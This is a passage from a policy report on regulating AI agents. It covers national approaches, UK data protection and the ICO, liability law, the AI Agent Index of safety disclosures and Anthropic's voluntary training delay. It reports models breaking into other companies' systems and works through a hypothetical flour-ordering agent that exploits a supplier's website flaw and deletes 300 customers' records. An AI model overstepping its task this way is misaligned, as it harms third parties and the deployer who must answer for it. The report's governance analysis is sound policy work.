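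The paper keeps the risk categories in the national guidelines, such as malicious use and loss of control, and also covers who gets hurt as a failure spreads. Both documents leave most enforcement to existing law. But India has made binding rules for AI-generated media, issuing strict ones in February 2026. Mohanty also expects agents to make that problem worse.

### How the three approaches compare

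| | Singapore | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an agent | A list of common features, such as planning and acting over several steps towards a user's goal | A system with autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution | None in Mohanty's paper, which focuses on what agents do |
| Legal force | Voluntary | The Opinions are policy; some narrower measures bind | The guidelines are voluntary; the paper has no official status |
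| Addressed to | Organisations that deploy agents | Government agencies, then developers, platforms and industry | AI companies, deployers and policymakers |
| Enforcement | General law and sector regulators | Filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, once regulators set the details | Existing law; Mohanty proposes independent checks |

The loose definitions do little harm while nobody can be fined under them, but they would matter a good deal if China turned its Opinions into binding rules. A developer might then argue that a payments agent without memory falls outside the Chinese definition, if a system must have all five of the listed abilities to qualify.

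### Evidence of changed practice

The clearest change followed a binding rule, China's Interim Measures, which took effect in July. Before then, the companies behind the Chinese apps Doubao and Qwen announced that they would switch off custom agents, and Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June. Doubao's operator attributed the shutdown to product adjustments but scheduled it for the day the rules came into force. Users lost access to their agents and, on Qwen, to their past conversations. This shows that Chinese companies respond to rules on humanlike chatbots, but not that they have changed how agents handle payments or files.

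The OpenClaw notices probably changed what some state employees installed, although the news reports give no count of removals. The industry pacts are too recent to judge, and there is no evidence yet that a company or regulator in India has adopted Mohanty's proposals.

Singapore has the most detailed examples of good practice, but they do not show that the framework caused it. Companies supplied the case studies themselves, and those with good practices to report are more likely to volunteer. Some may also have had the same controls before January. IMDA already advises organisations to record how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. It could begin to find out whether the advice works by collecting those figures, along with losses from agent errors, from companies that follow the framework and companies that don't.

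## Existing law: data protection and liability for what agents do

Most of the rules described so far mention AI in their text, but a company that uses an agent must also obey the ordinary law on personal data, contracts and negligence, just as it would if an employee did the work. Regulation may therefore look sparse only because people count laws with "AI" in the title. In a joint paper in March 2026, the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications agreed that existing UK rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply to agents, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

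Data protection and liability laws apply to what AI agents do, but it is less clear that the laws work, because somebody has to identify the responsible party and make it change its conduct or pay for the damage. Data protection law relies mainly on a regulator to do this, while liability law relies on the victim.

### The duty on whoever controls the data

An agent that reads email or customer records will nearly always process personal data. In the UK, that processing falls under the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Most of the duties rest on the "controller". *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes controllers as the main decision makers, with overall control over the purposes and means of processing. A controller must have a clear purpose for using personal data, use no more than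 that purpose needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and tell people how it uses their information.

Reed and colleagues explain that a controller cannot easily blame its agent, because the law requires a result rather than reasonable effort. The controller must also be able to show that it achieved that result. When an employer picks an agent that chooses its own methods, the employer is making a decision about how to process the data.

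The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence. Regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece similarly held Clearview AI responsible for software that had collected more than three billion facial images. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, although neither system was one, because the harm in both cases came from automated steps that no employee had individually approved.

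The duty is less strict in practice than on paper. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that followed official guidance can often expect only to have to fix the problem, and that regulators find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated failure. They call the resulting standard due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

The law also exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. A parent who lets OpenClaw read emails from school is probably exempt, and the foundation that maintains the software never receives the emails. If the parent uses a commercial model, the company that runs it may be the only organisation in the chain with duties, much as under the EU AI Act.

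### What the Information Commissioner has done

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, published in January, states that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, made the same point in October, saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". By then, following the summer's test incidents, the ICO had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

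The ICO also ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November. The 37-page document covers data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and the legal basis for processing. For each theme, the ICO describes the difficulty, sets out what it expects, and asks companies how they cope. The document is not binding. Rijo notes that the answers will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The ICO (2026) has also promised separate guidance on agents. Until the code and guidance appear, an employer can learn from the document roughly what the ICO expects on permissions and logs, but cannot rely on it as a safe harbour.

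For new consumer products, the ICO has relied on voluntary cooperation. Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK in November. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), officials had explained Meta's legal responsibilities before the launch, and Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. OpenAI accepted a similar scheme for "dots", its always-on assistants in ChatGPT, according to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*. These schemes may reveal problems early, and the ICO can use its legal powers if they do. But its statement on Muse does not specify what Meta has to report or how often.

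The ICO has not announced a penalty or a finding of breach over an agent. The formal investigations it confirmed in October are into X and xAI, and concern the Grok system's use of personal data and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images. Formal action is generally rare. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* notes that the ICO formally investigated only 2% of personal data breach reports.

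The ICO prefers to judge itself by changes in behaviour rather than by fines. Stan reports that ten large AI developers made or promised changes to how they handle personal data after two years of ICO scrutiny. But these changes mostly concern clearer information and stronger data rights, and might not have stopped an agent from breaking into somebody else's database.

### Where data protection law is under strain

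The ICO accepts that agents make some duties harder to meet. A company that sells an agent for open-ended tasks has a reason to describe the agent's purpose so broadly that the description limits nothing. Agents also tend to work better with more access, but the law allows only the data a task needs. The ICO therefore tells organisations not to give an agent information just because it might be useful later. A false detail in an agent's memory could distort many later decisions. The ICO also doubts whether organisations will effectively monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need other agents to supervise them.

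It can also be hard to tell who the controller is. Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* explains that a company using a closed model may lack meaningful control, because the developer's earlier decisions affect how the model behaves in use. The ICO proposes joint controllership, in which both companies share responsibility. That makes sense when both can influence the outcome, but a small employer has little power to negotiate such an arrangement with OpenAI.

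The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* (2026) acknowledges "tensions" between agents and existing data law, and asks whether the roles of controller and processor (a company that handles data on a controller's behalf) will still suit the technology. According to Stan, the ICO has separately told the government that current training practices make it hard for model developers to comply with data protection law. If so, it is awkward to rely on that law to govern agents built on their models.

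Data protection law covers only personal data, so an agent that wipes a company's stock list or orders too much flour may not break it. The International Bar Association reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed a single, independent AI oversight body set up by statute. The committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, not to agents. A single body could handle cases that no current regulator clearly covers, but it would need new rules to enforce. Without them, it would face the same uncertainty about who is responsible.

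### An unauthorised purchase and some deleted records

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to reorder flour. The owner tells it to spend no more than £2,000 but sets no limit in the software. The agent misreads a stock count and orders £20,000 of flour. It then tries to correct the order on the supplier's website, discovers that the site does not check permissions properly, and deletes the delivery records of 300 other customers. The bakery bought the agent from a software company, which rents the model from a large AI developer.

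| Claim | Who sues whom | What the claimant must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the flour | Supplier sues bakery in contract | The bakery placed an order | The supplier may have realised it was a mistake |
| Wasted money | Bakery sues software company in contract | The agent did not perform as promised | The contract may cap or exclude the loss |
| Lost records | Supplier sues any of the three in negligence | Carelessness caused a foreseeable loss | Nobody expected the agent to exploit the website |
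| Lost records | Supplier sues software company or model developer in product liability | A defective product caused the loss | The law may not cover software or business data |

In law, an agent is someone who can make contracts for another person, the principal. The principal is bound by those contracts if the agent has authority or appears to have it. Software is not a legal person, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Courts tend to treat it as a tool that its user has chosen for making contracts. The supplier could therefore normally rely on the order from the bakery's account, whatever the owner had privately told the software.

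There is an exception if the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake. A United Nations model law on automated contracting, which Reed and colleagues cite, takes a similar approach. An order ten times the usual size might make a salesperson suspicious, but the supplier's software may have accepted it before anyone saw it.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault, trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. The court had to decide whether the side that profited had known of the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the judges looked at what its programmer had known and believed, and they held the exchange in breach of contract. That approach works for a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to the bakery's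 agent, because no programmer chose the steps it took.

To win damages in negligence for the deleted records, the supplier must show that the bakery failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Leaving out the software limit was careless, but it led more directly to the oversized order than to the deletion. Few bakers would expect a flour-ordering program to find a security flaw in a website. The software company would have more trouble arguing that the loss was unforeseeable, especially after the summer's incidents. The supplier also contributed to the loss by leaving the flaw unfixed. In many countries, courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, which may include the cost of recreating data.

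The bakery may have unintentionally weakened the supplier's legal position by replacing a clerk with an agent. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule, called vicarious liability, depends on a person having committed the wrong, so it does not readily extend to software.

Product liability concerns the product rather than the user's conduct. In *Agentic AI Part II*, FKKS expects claims that sellers failed to warn customers about an agent's limitations and security risks, including the legal exposure when an agent enters other companies' systems. A clear warning could protect the software company from liability without helping the supplier, who never saw it. US courts have barely begun to decide whether a model is a product, a service or something new, according to The Next Web.

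### Proving fault along the supply chain

Several companies contributed to the deletion, a situation the think tank interface calls the "many hands" problem. As with the Lyon booking, each company knows only part of what happened. The supplier knows even less, and would have to obtain logs and test results from companies that have good reasons to keep them confidential.

The law can also discourage companies from finding out about problems. Reed and colleagues observe that a company with little monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while a company with detailed logs creates evidence against itself. A legal duty to keep records would reduce the advantage of monitoring less.

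Causation is difficult to prove even with good records. Courts usually ask whether proper care by the defendant would probably have prevented the loss. Suppose the software company carelessly left out a safeguard that would have prevented 40 deletions in every 100. The omission caused about 40 of every 100 losses, but each victim could fail in court because their own deletion would probably have happened anyway.

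Replays could supply better evidence. In the AI Security Institute's replays, an explicit order not to attack prevented most attacks. A claimant with results like these could argue that leaving out the order probably caused the harm. But an outside claimant may not have access to the version of the model needed for a replay.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defence that the system autonomously caused the harm (Srinivasan, 2026). That wording would cover all three companies in the bakery example.

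AB 316 stops a company from escaping liability just because its agent acted autonomously, but it leaves other defences in place, including those about causation and foreseeability. The bakery could not tell a Californian court that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable baker would have foreseen the deletion. These arguments are similar, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

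Srinivasan also argues that AB 316 assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user. If the supplier also used an agent, and the two agents together caused the deletion, a court might not be able to tell which company's system was at fault. She wants infrastructure for tracing agents' actions to be required before harm occurs and courts have to improvise.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

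The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules directly address several of the flour supplier's problems.

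The Directive does not cover the supplier's loss. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The supplier's delivery records are business data, and the bakery's £20,000 is a purely financial loss. A family whose paid AI assistant deleted their photographs would have a much better claim. If the assistant were free, open-source software that nobody supplied commercially, its developers would be exempt.

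The Directive also applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December, so older agents stay under the old rules. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion law, which was meant to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI and might have helped the supplier.

### Court decisions and the gap for model developers

Courts have held companies responsible for automated systems that they run themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$800. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court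 rejected the defences that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly.

These decisions support the view that existing law is adequate, at least for deployers. But Air Canada and Google offered the systems to the public themselves, and both cases were about false statements. Neither decision shows whether a model developer must compensate a stranger harmed by another company's agent.

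*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published on the legal website Just Security, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), on the same site, calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

The model developer is the hardest party to hold liable. In the bakery case, for example, it had no contract with the supplier and did not know the bakery existed. Agent Liability, an anonymous website and therefore a weak source, concludes that the deployer usually pays the harmed customer, while the model developer normally faces only contractual claims from the companies it supplies. Yet the most effective precaution might have been to train the model to stop before it touches other customers' records,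 which only the developer could have done.

Other lawyers think courts can deal with this by adapting existing law. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) finds that AI fits traditional legal frameworks better than people commonly assume. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that consumer protection and product liability law can address much of the problem. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was more cautious. He doubts that US courts will impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI companies if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still developing. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as they did in computer security.

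The case for relying on the courts is strongest for ordinary losses that happen often. After a few judgments about agents that overspend, software companies would soon build in spending limits. But somebody has to bring those cases, and few people will hire a lawyer over C$800. The case is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a judgment comes too late to protect the first victims.

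Legislators can also assign responsibility in advance. According to interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The Act's safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. Reed and colleagues suggest a similar test, that an agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. A clerk who deleted 300 customers' records would clearly fail that test. The test would be harder to apply to work that no person could do at the same speed or scale.

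The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to cause conflict over who pays. The draft SAFE AI Act would place much of the cost on developers.

### How insurers treat agents

If the bakery cannot pay a judgment, the supplier's compensation may depend on the bakery's insurance. Many business policies predate agents and do not mention them, so insurers and policyholders may disagree about whether the policies cover harm an agent causes. Some insurers have begun to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Most agents run on generative models, so a policy with a broad exclusion might not cover the deleted records. Specialists such as Armilla, which works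 with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sell separate cover for AI failures.

Insurers have reason to be careful about covering agents, because they normally set prices from past claims and agents have not been in wide use long enough to produce many. They may also face many claims at once, since a faulty update to a popular model could cause thousands of agents to make the same mistake in the same week, whereas fires at different bakeries are usually unrelated. An insurer willing to cover a bakery's agent could reasonably insist on a spending limit in the software, restricted permissions and a log of every action. Singapore's framework recommends much the same precautions, and a small business that needs insurance would find them hard to refuse.

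## The AI Agent Index and what companies do voluntarily

A developer can add a spending limit to an agent before an insurer, a court or a legislator requires one. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, is the best evidence of how much developers do voluntarily. It describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025.

### How the researchers built the Index

The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other databases and asked two experts on the Chinese market what was missing. A candidate had to meet the tests of agency and at least one of three other conditions: it attracted public interest (at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars), its developer was worth $1 billion, or its developer belonged to a recognised group such as the Frontier Model Forum. It also had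 to be publicly available, work without programming skills and handle general tasks. Claude Code met this last requirement because it can do many jobs besides programming by writing code, whereas a tool that only reviewed contracts would not. The final 30 comprise 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

The researchers recorded 45 items for every agent, or 1,350 in all, including which model it runs on, which actions need approval and who has tested it. A second person reviewed each entry. They used only public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behavior, so an entry about an approval prompt shows that the developer describes one, but not that it works.

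The AI Agent Index sent developers its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% of developers responded, and it received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The response rate may have been low partly because of the holidays.

### What developers disclose

| What the developer makes public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report ("system card") specific to the agent | 4 |
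| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3, with no information for 23 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

Eight of the 45 items concern safety, for a total of 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). The share without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information on one each.

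The four agents with their own safety reports are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one passage in the paper puts the number at two. Four may be too high, because the Index's source for Claude Code's internal safety results is a section on agentic misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The same model could behave differently in an agent with other tools and permissions. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer complains that many developers focus on the underlying model's safety and disclose little about the agent itself.

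The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". The four agents with safety reports are among them, but the developers of the other nine disclose no safety evaluation of the agent itself. The website does not define the phrase, and most agents can run at several levels of autonomy, so the total depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. Perplexity's Comet is clearly among the most autonomous, since users cannot easily steer it once a task begins. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no outside testing and no sandbox. Security researchers have provided some of the missing evidence about its safety by attacking it.

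Twenty-one agents have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, but websites can also recognise agents by technical means, so this figure is not a count of agents that hide from websites. Seven agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. The paper gives no total for agents that a website would fail to recognise.

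### What missing information proves

The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist. The Index measures transparency rather than safety. For example, a business software company that tests its agent thoroughly but shows the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement would look the same in the Index as a company that had never run a test. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but the researchers warn that the others may not document their practices publicly.

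A company's silence is still weak evidence of a problem, since good results are commercially useful to publish and developers had a month to correct any blanks. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Detailed results could help an attacker, and lawyers may worry that the results would become evidence in a later negligence suit. These reasons are less convincing when a developer publishes an agent's capability scores but no safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this selective reporting a weaker form of "safety-washing".

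Disclosure also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. It mainly gives a buyer or a regulator something to check, and an entry counts as complete whether the test results were good or bad. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that disclosed the most in the Index, and a few months later their models broke into other companies' systems. That doesn't show that their agents are more dangerous than Manus, because outsiders know so much about the incidents partly from the companies' own reports.

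### Changes since December 2025

Some entries are probably out of date, and the Index omits agents that became important later. OpenClaw is missing because it took off only in January 2026, and Meta's Muse agent and OpenAI's "dots" came even later.

The largest developers also face more pressure to disclose. California's SB 53 has required them to publish safety frameworks since January, and the EU has been able to demand information about their models since August. In September, six companies signed the White House accord, which also provides for board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But these measures mostly affect companies that were already the most open. Only three of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have agents in the Index. Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, which sell agents to businesses, did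 not sign, and business platforms were missing the most safety information.

### Voluntary measures and who checks them

| Measure | Who checks compliance | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The company and any evaluators it invites; California, for the largest frontier developers | The company decides, and may rewrite the framework; California can seek a penalty |
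| Agent-specific safety report | The company; sometimes outside testers | Bad publicity; possibly a legal claim if the report misled customers or investors |
| Permission prompts and activity logs | The user or deployer; security researchers | The developer may fix the fault; a customer may have a contract claim |
| Shared technical protocols | The software at the other end of the connection | The connection may fail, or a website may block the agent or sue its developer |
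| AIUC-1 certification | An accredited private assessor | The company could presumably lose its certificate, and perhaps customers who require one |

The AI Agent Index cites a company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, for half of the agents it covers. It found no framework for ten others.

The leading AI companies treat autonomy as a potentially dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent for autonomy, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Such tests help show whether an agent could escape human control, but they are less useful for deciding whether it should ask before cancelling another person's gym booking. That depends more on how the product team sets up approvals.

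Business platforms mostly define safety as data security and legal compliance, and they often hold certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. These certificates are useful, but they concern how a company protects information. An agent that keeps every customer record secure could still make other mistakes, such as ordering ten times too much flour.

A safety report on the agent itself can cover its tools, memory and approval steps, which a report on the model may leave out. Without one, readers may learn little about the agent's safety. HubSpot, for example, discloses that its agent underwent penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but not the methods or results. An employer comparing HubSpot with a competitor could not tell from this how often hidden instructions got through.

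Most developers require approval only for certain actions. Coding agents that run in a terminal typically ask before they edit files or run commands, and several browser agents ask before they log in or pay. By default, Claude Code can only read files, and the user must approve riskier actions, though the user can turn on automatic approval. It also offers a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network, so it can work inside those limits with fewer interruptions. The sandbox is a sensible response to alert fatigue, because its limits still hold when nobody is paying attention.

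Ten agents in the AI Agent Index show detailed records of their actions along with the model's written reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Four agents, including HubSpot's and IBM's, have no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once, which a company may hesitate to do if one of them handles its payroll.

Approval rules also tend to loosen over time. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial companies that introduced agents to support human decisions and then removed confirmation steps one at a time. Eventually the agents could take serious actions under rules written for a cautious trial, although nobody had decided that they should. Outside checks on this are limited. In April 2026 US bank regulators issued guidance on managing model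 risk, but they excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote and left each bank responsible for governing it.

Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic created to connect models to tools and data. Six support Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. Companies have a strong commercial reason to follow these formats, since an agent that gets them wrong may not connect at all. Following them does not prevent harmful mistakes, because a correctly formatted MCP message can still delete the wrong file.

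Identification protocols help outsiders more. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index to sign its web requests cryptographically. OpenAI publishes a key that websites can use to verify that a request came from the agent. If the Lyon agent signed its requests, the hotel could apply different rules to its booking, such as a longer cancellation period. The scheme works only for agents whose developers choose to use it, and a website that blocked every unsigned visitor would lose most of its human customers.

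The older robots.txt convention is weaker still. A website owner uses a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, but the file cannot block visitors that ignore it. Perplexity argues that Comet need not follow rules written for web crawlers because it acts for a person. That is reasonable when someone asks Comet to read a page they could open themselves, but less so when thousands of agents check the same shop every minute. Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping feature, so a court may settle part of this question.

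AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents, named after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It lists objectives that an assessor can check, including one to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". In October 2026 the company and the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, launched a joint certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). In November the accounting firm Sensiba announced that it had become an accredited assessor (Sensiba, 2026). Two weeks later BlackLine said it was the first platform for agents in financial operations to earn the certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

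Certification could help a small business that cannot test an agent itself. But Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1 sets objectives without specifying how software should enforce them while the agent runs. Their own prototype checks each action outside the language model and refuses anything that no rule permits. It can also attach duties to a permission, such as letting an agent install software only if the agent notifies the head of security. A certificate would be more informative if the assessor had tested such controls with the customer's own tools and settings.

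In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai asks who audits the AI auditors hired under the White House accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors. The question is still fair, because an assessor whose clients can go elsewhere has a reason to be lenient.

### Anthropic's delay and pause

Anthropic gave a more demanding test of voluntary restraint on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for new laws and described steps that his company had already taken. Some headlines combined these into a single pause, but they affect different stages of development:

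- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.
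- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from model development to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. No law required any of this. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

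Anthropic's training delay may have little effect on AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A major reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic has postponed one training run but not the research that improves later models.

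The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is therefore asking for a legal wait several times longer than the one it is trying itself. This is consistent if the main obstacle is competition, because a law would slow its rivals too.

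These figures measure time, so they don't show how much safer a model became. Six weeks of security work could make a model harder to steal even if the model arrived only three days late. The release pause should also keep stronger models away from people who would misuse them. But neither step changes the agents already on sale, and filters against misuse would not have helped the man at the gym, who had no bad intentions.

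Outsiders also have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose such a public claim if it were false. Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which may let them check some of its claims. But they work there because the company invited them.

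Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its decision to delay the model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The delay may not explain the rise, because rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. Continuing the delay will be harder if a competitor releases a better model in January and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own safety work.

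### The case for and against relying on companies

The best argument for voluntary measures is that companies can adopt them quickly. Anthropic could delay a training run as soon as its leaders agreed, and OpenAI could sign its agent's web requests without waiting for a government to choose a technical standard. The EU's duties for recruitment agents, by contrast, will not apply until December 2027. Developers also know their systems better than regulators do. Anthropic, for example, could decide that its filters were inadequate because it had tested them.

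Good practices can also spread between companies, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but objects that a leading company also pushes its rivals to develop powerful AI faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how good the copied practices are, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's are badly inadequate.

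Voluntary measures are also selective and easy to reverse. The developers in the Index chose what to publish, and the scored comparison of AI rules found that company frameworks barely cover economic harm. Anthropic sets the standard for ending its own delay, and it could drop the 14-day wait if the experiment proved too expensive. Competition makes this more likely. Amodei describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real". He wants legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block unsafe models. Staufer and colleagues also conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

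Customer pressure can make up for some of this. A bank can refuse to buy an agent that has no activity log, and a developer that wants the contract will probably add one. Such pressure works less well for people an agent affects without their consent. The volunteer who maintains a software project and the stranger on a gym waiting list are not the developer's customers, so they cannot influence it by refusing to buy.

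## Why regulation is sparse, and what would follow from each explanation

Customers have little reason to demand protection for strangers, so providing it is usually left to the law. Yet few binding rules deal with what agents do. Six explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true, but they call for different remedies. An outdated law needs an amendment, but if governments avoid binding limits because they fear falling behind their rivals, they need some kind of agreement with those rivals.

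### Old laws and fixed products

Legislators cannot easily write rules for products they have never seen, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were widely available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which compares several regimes, also attributes China's lack of rules for agents to timing. China has legislated for each generation of AI as it arrived, and an official framework mentioned agents in 2025, so the paper predicts that dedicated rules will follow.

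Timing explains less about recent laws. Agents were already in wide use when EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026. They added a ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images, but no category for agents. Drafting can also be quick, though agreement seems to take much longer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks. More than four months later it is still not law, and FPF noted this year that Congress had introduced many AI bills but made limited progress towards enacting them.

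Laws written since 2025 mostly don't cover tools and permissions in much more depth than older ones, which suggests that timing isn't the main cause. California's SB 53 and the federal bills still place their duties on developers of advanced models. This better fits a second explanation, that legislators regulate AI as a fixed product with known uses, an approach that Gardhouse and colleagues call "artifact-centric". Much of an agent's risk, however, comes from access that someone gives it later.

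*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a medical example in which an agent reads a note that a patient declines further testing, but books a test anyway because the system did not record where its instructions came from. The paper argues that a hospital could comply with every instrument in the comparison without preventing the error or having a record of it.

The EU's treatment of general assistants fits this explanation well, since an assistant's legal status depends on what its developer wrote before anyone used it. Singapore fits badly, because IMDA, its media and technology regulator, understood that risk depends on permissions and addressed the organisations that set them, yet its framework is still voluntary rather than binding.

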